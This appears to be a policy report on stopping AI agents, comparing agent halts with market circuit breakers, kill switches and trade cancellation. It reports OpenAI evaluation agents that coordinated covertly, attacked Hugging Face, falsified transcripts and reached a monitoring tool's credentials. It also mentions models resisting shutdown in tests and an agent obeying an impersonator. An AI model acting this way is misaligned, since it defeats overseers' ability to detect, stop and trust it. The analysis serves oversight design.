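| Message or transaction rate | Never | Night of 8 July, if the alarm treated any steady flow of messages as abnormal |
| Near-duplicate actions | Never, with only two sellers | Morning of 11 July, as agents converged on Hugging Face |
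| New agents | Never | Only false alarms, because OpenAI started the agents itself |
| Concentration of computing use | Never | Probably never, because a large evaluation was expected to use a lot |
| Who talks to whom | Perhaps after some days, as two sellers kept reacting to each other | 8 July, at the first exchange of messages |

Monitoring which agents communicated with each other would have given more than two days' warning of the attack. Monitoring for near-duplicate actions would not have given advance warning, but it could still have limited the damage, because participation climbed quickly from about 06:00 UTC on 11 July and the agents did not gain deeper control of Hugging Face's servers until about 16:00.

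The early warning was possible because these agents were supposed to have no contact at all, so a single message was abnormal and false alarms were hardly a concern. In an agent economy, where agents are supposed to deal with one another, a platform would have to look for unusual patterns, such as one agent directing a large share of the work. The coordinator's activity on 9 July might have stood out, but so would the activity of a busy legitimate contractor.

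The agents also interfered with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified entries, although all those it found were small tests. On 19 July other agents broke into OpenAI's systems and could read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitor may become unreliable during an incident if the agents involved can reach it.

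Some real alarms went off well before the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that in late May one of its teams noticed agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity, which staff traced to an evaluation in which agents were using such a board. They decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July heavy traffic from agents crashed the software service that hosted the board, and an alert followed the next day. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its evaluations on 7 July. Agents had built a new board by the following night. The next alert OpenAI describes came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

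A better signal would also have needed someone with the authority to act on it. The staff who responded on 27 June had correctly identified the message board, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not appreciate its importance when work resumed. Such authority is harder to arrange when the agents belong to many firms.

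## Where a halt could sit without a central exchange

An exchange can halt trading, whatever the traders' programs do next, because no trade takes place until it matches a buyer with a seller. Its members have also agreed to rules that allow halts, and everyone else has to trade through a member. In 2010, E-mini traders couldn't trade the contract elsewhere because it was listed only at CME.

The market in US shares is a closer parallel to an economy of agents, since the same share trades on many exchanges. As the 2010 crash showed, one exchange's pause does not bind the others. A market-wide halt stops trading on all of them. A common halt can therefore work without a central exchange if there is a known list of venues, a signal they all accept and a regulator that can make them obey it.

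Agents that hire, pay and message one another rely on many services, which operate under different contracts and often in different countries. No rule requires those services to halt together. Reid and colleagues point out that once agents from several organisations share an environment, no single organisation can reach the whole system.

### Seven places to stop agents

An agent needs several services to act, so withdrawing one may be enough to stop it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six technical points where this could happen: the model, the connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms usually operate the two sets of servers. Perez concludes that a halt at one point does not stop the whole system.

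The table compares the companies and software that agents in an economy would depend on. The entries describe typical arrangements, and individual services will differ. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and carry out transactions automatically.

| Place | Information available | Whom a halt stops | Ways round it | Who can order and lift it | Harm from a mistaken halt |
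|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and replies, but not always the resulting actions | Every agent using its models | Another provider, or a downloaded model | The provider, sometimes a government | All customers lose the model, including harmless ones |
| Cloud host | Computing use and network traffic | Programs on its servers | Another host, or the deployer's own machines | The host, or a court | Unrelated websites and databases may go down |
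| Payment network or stablecoin issuer | Payer, payee and amount | Anyone paying through it | Another currency, credit, or actions that cost nothing | The network or issuer, a court or a regulator | Wages and bills go unpaid |
| Identity registry | Each agent's owner and status | Agents whose partners check the registry | Partners that don't check, or a new identity | The registry's operator | Honest agents cannot prove who they are |
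| Marketplace | Offers, jobs and payments on its platform | Every agent on the platform | A rival marketplace, or direct dealing | The operator, under its own rules | Jobs stop halfway and clients miss deadlines |
| Communication protocol | None, because it is only a set of rules | Nobody, unless server operators cooperate | An older version or a different protocol | Each server operator separately | Every service that honours the halt loses contact |
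| Smart contract | Every transaction sent to it, but usually no names | All its users, if the code includes a pause | A copy of the contract, or a similar one | Whoever holds the administrator's key, or an automatic rule | Users cannot withdraw money or add collateral |

A large model provider can probably stop more agents at once than anyone else in the table. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against a known way around the models' safeguards. The order did not concern a runaway group of agents, but it shows that a halt at this level can cut off many users it was not aimed at.

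Deployers can also prepare for such a halt by keeping a second model ready. Breeden said in June that open-source models may lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months. A deployer that has downloaded an open-source model can run it without any provider's permission.

A halt at the server or the connection to a tool has the advantage of not depending on the model's cooperation. When a model writes "send this email", nothing is sent until an ordinary program carries out the request. Perez points out that someone who controls that program can cancel the program's password or cut its connection.

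Payment networks can halt only activity that requires payment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need to pay one another to post messages or divide up work, so freezing payments would probably have achieved little. Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself, without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A service under attack can block access without identifying the attacker, but this protects only that service.

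Of the seven, a marketplace is the most like an exchange, because it has a rulebook and its operator can refuse a transaction. A communication protocol such as MCP or A2A is the least like one, because anyone can use its published rules and there is no central machine to switch off. A future version could require each server to check for a halt signal before passing on a message, but server operators would still have to adopt that version and obey the signal.

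### How much a partial halt leaves running

Suppose a halt covers a share *h* of all activity, and a fraction *r* of the halted activity moves elsewhere. The share that continues is

(1 − *h*) + *hr* = 1 − *h*(1 − *r*).

Suppose a halt covers 60% of activity (*h* = 0.6) and half of that activity moves elsewhere (*r* = 0.5). Then 40% of activity never stopped and another 30% has moved, so 70% continues. This movement is called leakage.

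Leakage also raises activity in the places that stay open from 1 − *h* to 1 − *h*(1 − *r*), as the table shows for an *r* of 0.5.

| Share covered by the halt | Share of activity that continues | Activity at the places still open |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 1.75 times normal |
| 80% | 60% | 3 times normal |
| 95% | 52.5% | 10.5 times normal |

A wider halt stops more activity overall but can put far more strain on whatever stays open. In practice, a small marketplace could not handle ten times its normal business, so either *r* would fall or the marketplace would break down.

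*r* also depends on how long the halt lasts and how hard it is to switch. Few traders could have opened an account elsewhere during CME's five-second pause. An agent already set up with two model providers could switch almost immediately, while moving a large database to a new cloud host might take days.

Halts on two services can together stop more activity than either would alone. For example, a model provider's halt and a payment network's halt might each leave 70% of activity running. If all the activity needs both services, and escaping one halt doesn't change an agent's chance of escaping the other, the two together would leave 49% (0.7 × 0.7) running. The payment network's halt would not stop activity that needs no payment.

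### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrencies trade on many venues, and no rule requires them to halt together. On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports, CoinGecko reports. Crypto prices then fell sharply for about half an hour before partly recovering, according to BIS. Real news started the fall and automatic selling made it worse, so it was only partly a flash crash.

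Much of that selling came from perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader who puts up $1,000 as collateral for a $10,000 position loses the full $1,000 if the price moves 10% the wrong way. The venue protects itself by automatically closing the position before that point, which is called liquidation. When many traders have bet on a rise, these forced sales lower the price and trigger more liquidations. BIS found that some crypto platforms let customers borrow enough to hold positions worth 150 times their own money. A 0.7% fall in price wipes out the customer's money in such a position.

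Reported liquidations totaled $19 billion, more than twice the previous record. BIS calls this a lower bound, because exchanges report only one or two liquidations per second. Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* puts the total at just over $5 billion, still about 17 times the daily average.

If a forced sale raises too little to cover a trader's loss and the venue's insurance fund cannot pay the difference, the venue may close winning traders' positions and use part of their gains. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes this as a last resort that spreads losses by a published rule. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counted about $2.05 billion of such closures on Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange, across 75 coins and concentrated in a five-minute window. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) put the shortfall at $304.5 million and the amount taken from winning traders at $704.6 million.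 Some of those traders may have held the positions to offset losses elsewhere. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* advises firms that hedge this way to check a venue's rules beforehand.

Each venue followed its own rules. The commentary *gone in 60 seconds*, by the law firm Seward & Kissel, notes that every crypto exchange chooses its own halt system or has none, and argues that isolated shutdowns can lead to further liquidations. Reverre, writing for the London Stock Exchange Group, also describes the liquidations as uncoordinated.

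An outage at Binance, one of the largest venues, worked like a badly designed halt. Overloaded systems made it hard for customers to close their positions. Prices on Binance diverged from those elsewhere, and the stablecoin USDe, meant to be worth one dollar, fell to $0.65 there. Customers had used USDe and two similar tokens as collateral, so their positions suddenly looked underfunded. The resulting liquidations reportedly cost them $600 million, and Binance announced $283 million in compensation. Unlike CME's pause in 2010, the outage made it hard for customers to act while automatic liquidations continued, which may be worse than having no halt.

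A common pause might have given customers time to add collateral and Binance time to notice its faulty prices. But pausing is risky for a venue, because losing positions can keep losing value in the meantime. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that when traders hold their own coins, a venue often cannot recover the money afterwards, so it needs a rule that restores its solvency at once. Crypto venues would probably have to demand more collateral to pause safely for 15 minutes. Nearly four months after the crash, the exchanges still disagreed about its cause.

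The crash also shows that market share is a poor guide to *h*. Hyperliquid held about 5% of open positions before the crash but accounted for half of the reported liquidation losses. Its true share of losses was lower, because its data were complete and other venues' were not. Even so, a halt on every other venue would have covered about 95% of open positions and could still have missed a large part of the forced selling.

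### Tiered breakers for agents

The most developed proposal for agents, *Distributional AGI Safety*, starts by creating the control over access that an exchange already has. Agents trade inside a market whose every connection to the outside world is known, monitored and controlled. Software checks for sudden jumps in how often agents deal with one another, a group gaining an unusual share of resources, and a rapid increase in new tools.

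The breaker's lower tiers raise transaction costs or limit requests for particular fast-moving agents or one part of the market. The top tier pauses all non-essential activity. A halt automatically triggers an analysis, and full activity resumes once the analysts have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

In an emergency the market could also disable risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves. When an agent is stopped, the work it has delegated has to stop too. If agent A has hired B, and B has hired C, stopping A leaves B and C running unless the market has tracked the whole chain. The proposal therefore calls for such tracking, and for a safe way to restart work after a mistaken halt.

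The proposal sets no thresholds and does not define "non-essential", a definition that would matter a great deal to a hospital or a power company. Its gate also conflicts with the purpose of the market. Agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, but every connection that lets them do so can also let harm spread beyond the market. If a person has to approve important actions, the agents may produce more requests than anyone can read.

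*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests keeping the triggers secret and changing them, to keep agents from staying just below a fixed threshold. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, since agents could not tell how close a halt was. But outsiders would find it harder to check whether the operator had applied its rules fairly, which is easy with a published 7% threshold.

Reid and colleagues propose a circuit breaker that responds when many agents switch marketplaces at once. It could detect leakage as it happens, but only if marketplaces share their data. Reid and colleagues also propose requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting action. The delay always applies, so it works without first detecting a problem, but it slows harmless transactions too.

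A halt could also be part of a smart contract. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) gives an invented example in which a "Guardian Contract" monitors agents that check companies against sanctions lists. When one agent receives corrupted data, its approval rate for companies in the United Arab Emirates rises from the usual 89.2% to 94%, and the contract intervenes 11 seconds after the trouble starts. Such a small change would be a poor trigger in practice, because an agent that had checked 50 companies would reach 94% by chance about one time in five. It would have to check about 380 before the gap reached three standard deviations.

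None of these three designs appears to have run in a live agent economy. The closest tests, including those of Kohli's privacy-preserving breaker and Wang and Saxena's freeze, are simulations of markets with prices.

### Breeden's question

In June 2026, Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Breeden suggested using simulations to find out whether markets need them or are already resilient enough, and whether developers could build public policy aims into agents' goals. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* made the guardrails sound more definite by reporting that the Bank was exploring the switches themselves, whereas Breeden had asked whether they were needed.

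Existing halts stop AI traders along with everyone else when prices fall far enough. A new guardrail would add the most if it acted earlier, or if it stopped only the AI traders, as Wang and Saxena's freeze did. Like Kohli's breaker, a guardrail for AI traders alone would work only if brokers or exchanges knew which orders came from agents, and perhaps which model each agent used. Breeden did not say how a regulator would establish, while prices were falling, that a model was faulty.

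### Breakers in decentralised finance

Decentralised finance (DeFi) offers trading and lending through smart contracts, and its developers have designed a circuit breaker that does not rely on a price. Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* reported the launch of the proposed standard, ERC-7265, in 2023, after DeFi services had lost about $292 million across 85 security incidents in six months.

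The breaker measures how fast tokens leave a service. If a lending service holds $100 million and allows net withdrawals of 30% a day, a thief who finds a flaw in its code could take at most $30 million before the breaker acts. The developers choose in advance whether the breaker then rejects further withdrawals or holds them for a set time. The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* describes the breaker as a back-stop that catches tokens before they leave the service.

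QuillAudits' *Defusing DeFi Hacks* presents the breaker as a backup in case the main code has a flaw. But the breaker counts only the withdrawals that pass through it, and a service with unchangeable code cannot add one later. It also cannot distinguish a theft from a panic, and the limit could have a magnet effect, with honest customers rushing to withdraw before it is reached.

*(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum* raises the more basic objection that a breaker deliberately adds a way to stop the system. Its author reviews the security of Ethereum software and normally treats anything that can stop a system from running as a vulnerability. In the lending example, an attacker could deposit $45 million, wait a day and ask for it back. That is 31% of the new total of $145 million, so the request would trip the breaker and lock in every other customer's money. The attacker's own money would be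 stuck too, but someone who had bet on the service's failure might accept that.

The author knew of no version in live use at the time. Adoption later stalled, partly because DeFi services depend on one another. If one service delays withdrawals, another that needs the money may be unable to pay its own customers.

Still, the trigger is useful for agents because it doesn't depend on a price. A platform could limit how much money or data can leave an account in an hour, or how many new agents one agent can start. Such a limit caps the damage even if nobody understands the cause.

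### Who may order a halt, and who may lift it

Having the technical means to stop agents is of limited use if nobody has clear authority to use them. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of those seven concern stopping a system while it is running:

- The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to press it. The European Commission can separately order a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model.
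- In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts that a power spread so widely, with no dedicated organisation behind it, would work in an emergency.
- In Vietnam, authorities can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop their models or suspend a particular kind of use. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents. Congress has not passed the bill.

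These rules mostly concern one provider or system at a time, so they would not make a model provider, a payment network and several marketplaces stop together. None of the 40 documents fully explains when activity may resume. By contrast, a US stock halt at the 7% threshold ends after 15 minutes without anyone having to decide that the danger is over.

More legal power would not solve the whole problem. Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80% nothing stopped the system. In 632 cases, a stop was possible in principle but missing. The missing element was legal in 506 of these, though that count depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes and similar content. For systems that acted autonomously, the missing element was usually technical.

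### The danger of a master switch

A service that can halt every agent would attract attackers. In 2017 a Saudi petrochemical plant shut down by accident, and only because of this did investigators discover the malicious software that had caused it, later named Triton. Attackers had built the software to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. An attacker who controlled a halt for agents could similarly disable it before causing harm, or use it to stop a whole economy.

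The operator might also misuse the switch. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of its central infrastructure. After the October 2025 crash, some traders accused crypto exchanges of stopping trading to limit their own losses and blaming technical faults. The newsletter writer Molly White reported that the founder of a rival exchange had called for an investigation. The accusation is unproven, but an exchange that trades or lends on its own account has a motive to do this.

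Governments can also order a halt without fully explaining why. When the US ordered the June suspension of Anthropic's models, it disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do much the same. Outsiders had little evidence to judge who was right.

US stock markets limit this danger by dividing the power to halt trading. A regulator approves the rule, a published price triggers it, and each exchange stops its own trading, so no official has to choose the moment. Agent platforms without a price would often need a person to judge when to halt, so they need other limits. A halt could expire after an hour unless a separate body renewed it. A single operator could be allowed to slow agents but not stop them, because slowing harmless agents by mistake does less damage than shutting them off.

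These limits favour several smaller halts over one master switch, even though some activity would leak between them. Breeden raised the question of backup services in finance, asking whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a cyberattack, as in a Ukrainian banking programme launched in 2022. A similar arrangement between model providers would protect customers from a mistaken halt, but it would also let runaway agents switch providers and keep running. A regulator could require backup providers to accept only services it has named in advance, such as hospitals and payroll, until the halt ends.

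## Stopping a single agent or firm

Unlike a trading halt, a kill switch stops only one agent or firm. Kill switches differ in who controls them, what they stop and what they leave in place. A broker's switch might block new orders from one customer, while an exchange's might cut off a whole firm and cancel its waiting orders. In both cases, the customer or firm still holds what it has already bought.

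### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new program for small investors' orders. To join, Knight had rewritten part of its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The fullest account of what went wrong is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

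Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router. The move left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was full, but Knight did not retest it.

The new code also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In late July Knight installed the code on the router's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

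When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

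In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all volume and the price moved by more than 10%. But its purchases and sales nearly balanced overall, so a halt based on a share index would probably not have been triggered, as in August 2007.

### Why it took 45 minutes

The first warnings came well before trading began. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and listed the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

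After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed that limit in under a second. No software enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Going back to an earlier version is a common repair, but this earlier version still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders now set it off on those servers as well.

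Knight presumably could have disconnected the router at any time. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but the SEC found no procedure for halting a malfunctioning router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Disconnecting it would have interrupted service to customers, and the benefit was uncertain until someone understood the problem. Without a rule, engineers would understandably look for the fault first.

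The rule could have been to disconnect the router if it traded more shares than customers had ordered, but Knight had no control that compared the two. Even a clear rule may not be enough if a person has to apply it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. An automatic cut-off avoids this hesitation but will sometimes disconnect a router that is working properly. Firms also need to rehearse a stop, because Knight's staff learned what removing the code would do only by trying it in a live market.

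### What a stopped agent leaves running

Knight's faulty software ran on eight known servers, but an AI agent's work may be spread much more widely. Shutting down the agent's own program does not stop any tasks it has given to other agents, copies of itself it has started on other machines or payments it has scheduled. It also does not withdraw any offers that somebody can still accept.

Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, cites a May 2026 field note on managing groups of agents, in which the company Arize warns that stopping a lead agent while its workers keep running is usually a mistake. The workers can keep spending money on a task nobody wants any more. The language model cannot reliably keep track of every worker, so the ordinary software that runs the agents has to keep the list. That software also has to block any message saying the abandoned task is complete.

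Work delegated to another firm's agent is harder to stop. A deployer can shut down workers on its own servers, but it can only withdraw the instructions and permissions it gave the other firm's agent.

Permissions that expire would help. Perez describes proposals for computer chips that work only while someone keeps renewing their authorization. Delegated permissions could work the same way. Suppose each permission lasts ten minutes, agent A has hired B, and B has hired C. If A stops, B's permission runs out within ten minutes. B might renew C's permission just before that, so C could continue for up to 20 minutes. Each further agent in the chain could continue for up to ten minutes longer than the one before it. A central service that issued every permission could stop the whole chain within ten minutes, but then all the agents would depend on that service.

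### Halted halfway through a purchase

Suppose a pump maker's agent has to buy 1,000 motors, 1,000 housings and 1,000 controllers from three suppliers. At noon a monitor flags unusual spending and someone halts the agent. It has already paid $40,000 for the motors, which ship tomorrow afternoon. It has agreed to buy the housings for $25,000, with payment due tomorrow. It has also offered $35,000 for the controllers, and that supplier has until 5 p.m. today to accept.

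| Choice | Motors | Housings | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Arrive | Supplier cancels when the payment is late | Supplier may accept, and the company then owes $35,000 |
| Finish | Arrive | Arrive | Arrive if the supplier accepts |
| Unwind | Company cancels for a $4,000 fee | Company cancels for a $2,000 fee | Company withdraws the offer before 5 p.m. |

Freezing is quick and doesn't require judging whether the purchase was sensible. But it doesn't freeze the suppliers, so the company could end up with motors and controllers but no housings, and be unable to build any pumps.

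The choice between finishing and unwinding depends on how likely it is that the agent was buying the wrong parts. Say that wrong parts would lose the company $60,000 after resale, and that unwinding a correct purchase would cost $9,000 in delays on top of the $6,000 in fees. If *p* is the probability that the purchase is wrong, the average costs are:

- finishing: $60,000 × *p*
- unwinding: $6,000 + $9,000 × (1 − *p*)

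These are equal when *p* is about 22%. Below that the company should finish, and above it the company should unwind.

At noon nobody knows *p*, so a sensible response is to freeze the agent, withdraw the offer for the controllers, and check the purchase before tomorrow's deadlines. This may lose the deal, but it keeps the other choices open. The response works only if somebody knows about the 5 p.m. deadline.

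Unwinding also takes preparation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes pairing each action that has outside effects with another that compensates for it, such as an order with its cancellation. It says this is where current production systems fall furthest short of its design. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a language model asked to work out the compensating actions may make them up.

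### A safe stopped state

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, does not define that state. Practice is more developed in chemical plants, where engineers define a safe state in advance and operators follow a set sequence to reach it, because cutting the power in the middle of a reaction can cause the accident they want to prevent. Plants are also commonly designed so that losing power or a control signal moves them towards the safe state.

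For AI agents, a workable definition has four parts. An agent is in a safe stopped state when:

- neither the agent, its copies nor the agents it has hired can take new actions on its behalf;
- a person or another system has a list of its open commitments and is responsible for meeting or cancelling each one;
- anything that will still happen automatically is acceptable;
- the records needed to investigate or resume the work are intact.

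By this definition, Knight was not safe when its router stopped, because it still had to deal with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, except for any trades the exchanges might cancel.

The right state to leave a stopped agent in depends on its job. A trading agent can usually cancel its unfilled orders and keep its shares, since forced selling can deepen a crash. An agent that controls a water supply cannot just stop. Perez imagines one that diverts power from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent would not bring the plants back at once, and people would need another source of water for days.

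Such systems need a fallback that somebody has prepared and tested. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the government consider requiring developers to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Knight's attempted fix shows why the earlier version needs testing too.

### What a kill switch for agents needs

A kill switch should work without the model's cooperation, through the ordinary software that carries out its requests. If the model has to reason about a stop command, stopping it will take longer, and the model may misunderstand the command. In controlled tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

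Agents can also obey too readily. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges. The check on who is giving the command therefore has to be outside the model as well.

Someone other than the deployer should also be able to stop the agent, because the deployer may be asleep, may not have noticed the problem or may profit from letting it continue. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes giving this power to authorized overseers, and possibly to automated systems that react faster than people. A broker or other access provider is often well placed to stop an agent because it can cut off one customer's agent without affecting other customers.

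If the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a stop under the House of Representatives bill, the developer would have to preserve the model and its activity data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.

The bill would cover only firms that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. Those firms would include large model providers, but not the pump maker. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* linked the bill's introduction to the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack began in an evaluation, so it is unclear whether the bill would have applied.

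Restarting an agent safely requires an accurate record of what it has already done. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for agents whose instructions change partway through a task. It first removes the old run's permission to act, then limits what that run can still do and certifies which finished work its replacement can use. In replays of recorded interruptions of coding agents, no outdated output got through. The test did not involve purchases or other commitments to outsiders, which are harder to track.

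If the pump maker's new run had no record of the motors, it might buy them again. Knight's router failed in much the same way. Another part of the firm's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but that information never reached the router.

### How far current products and firms have got

OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* has a section on building agents that people can interrupt. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 agent products and found a way to pause or stop the agent in 20. It found none for four products that act autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms offered only a way to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have had an undocumented stop, and some documented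 stops may not work well.

The professional association ISACA polled more than 600 IT and business professionals in Europe in 2026. According to Compare the Cloud's *AI Governance and Enterprise Risk*, 59% did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 21% said it could do so within half an hour. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $300 million in that time.

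A survey of 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026 asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risks. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* reports that 34% chose kill-switch procedures and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The 72% in the headline is the sum of the two. A bank may also have a kill switch and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations, so the survey is weaker evidence that banks lack kill switches than the headline suggests.

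Model developers' own rules have a similar gap. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding a model's development or release, but not for halting a model that is already running. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 shows that a developer can halt running models without a written plan, but a deployer with one faulty agent needs a way to stop only that agent.

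## Cancelling trades and undoing what agents have done

Stopping a faulty agent prevents further damage but doesn't undo what it has already done. Stock exchanges can sometimes cancel trades, as they did on the evening of 6 May 2010. The market had already recovered by then, so cancelling the worst trades can't have caused the recovery, and the episode doesn't show that an economy of agents would recover by undoing transactions.

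### Two recoveries on 6 May 2010

Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the Dow Jones index reached its low at 2:47 p.m. and regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. The exchanges agreed which trades to cancel only as markets were closing, about an hour after most prices had recovered (Schapiro, 2010), so buyers had come back without knowing which of their trades would stand.

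The exchanges cancelled every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. on May 6, 2010, at a price at least 60% above or below the last price at or before 2:40. PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010) reported that they cancelled nearly 21,000 trades. That was roughly one in 800 of the more than 17 million trades in listed shares and funds between 2 and 3 p.m. About 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more were exchange-traded funds, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). About 86% of all securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price, and they recovered without the help of cancellations.

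Cancelling trades reversed losses. An investor who had sold a $40 share for one cent, for example, got the share back. But the prospect of cancellation may have slowed the recovery in prices. Some firms' trading systems had shut down automatically during the fall, and in deciding what to do next, these firms considered, among other things, that exchanges might cancel trades, FOW reported.

### The rules for clearly erroneous trades

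Exchanges call a trade "clearly erroneous" if its price is too far from a reference price, usually the price of the previous trade. In October 2009, seven months before the crash, the SEC (2009) approved the first consistent standard for all US stock exchanges. Before that, whether a trade was cancelled could depend on which exchange had handled it.

The standard set minimum distances, which were 10% for events involving five or more securities. It also let exchanges choose a higher threshold, and on 6 May they chose 60%. The exchange BATS later said that the delay in announcing the cancellations came from the time it took to agree on that percentage. An order by the SEC (2010) that September removed most of this discretion:

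| Situation | Distance from the reference price at which exchanges cancel |
|---|---|
| A halt in a single share | 10% for shares up to $25, 5% from $25 to $50, 3% above $50 |
| 5 to 19 securities affected within five minutes | 10% |
| 20 or more securities affected within five minutes | 30% |

Exchanges generally had to act within 30 minutes of detecting the trade. They kept some freedom to choose the reference price when many securities were involved. Two of the firms that commented on the proposal thought this left the process too arbitrary.

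Any cut-off treats very similar losses differently. If a share traded at $40 at 2:40 p.m. on 6 May, an investor who sold 1,000 shares at $16 had the sale cancelled and lost nothing, while one who sold at $16.50 lost $23,500. FOW reported that the exchanges let many more trades at badly depressed prices stand than they cancelled. Traders may also try to exploit a published threshold. One commenter warned that a trader could cause an erroneous trade in one extra security, push the event into the "20 or more" category, and so keep trades that were 25% away from the market.

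### Who loses when an exchange cancels

The buyer in a cancelled trade may have done nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of those $40 shares at $15 when almost nobody else was buying, and resold them a minute later at $35, making $20,000. If the exchange then cancels the purchase but not the sale, the trader owes 1,000 shares and has to buy them at $40, losing $5,000. Traders who expect this have less reason to buy in a crash, when buyers are most needed.

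Four commenters wanted exchanges to adjust the price of such trades instead of cancelling them. If the exchange had moved the purchase price from $15 to $36, the trader would have lost $1,000 and owed no shares, and the original seller would have received a fairer price. The commenters argued that this would remove the worst uncertainty, because traders who don't know what they own tend to stop trading or to hedge positions they may not have. But the buyer would pay a price it never agreed to.

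Futures exchanges avoid some of these problems by preventing bad trades, as CME does with Stop Logic. Several commenters urged the SEC to adopt a similar mechanism for shares, and Limit Up-Limit Down later provided one.

### Why most of Knight's trades stood

When Knight Capital's router ran out of control in August 2012, it traded in 154 stocks. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of them, because prices in the rest had not moved enough to meet the 30% threshold. Knight had to keep or sell off what it had bought in those other stocks.

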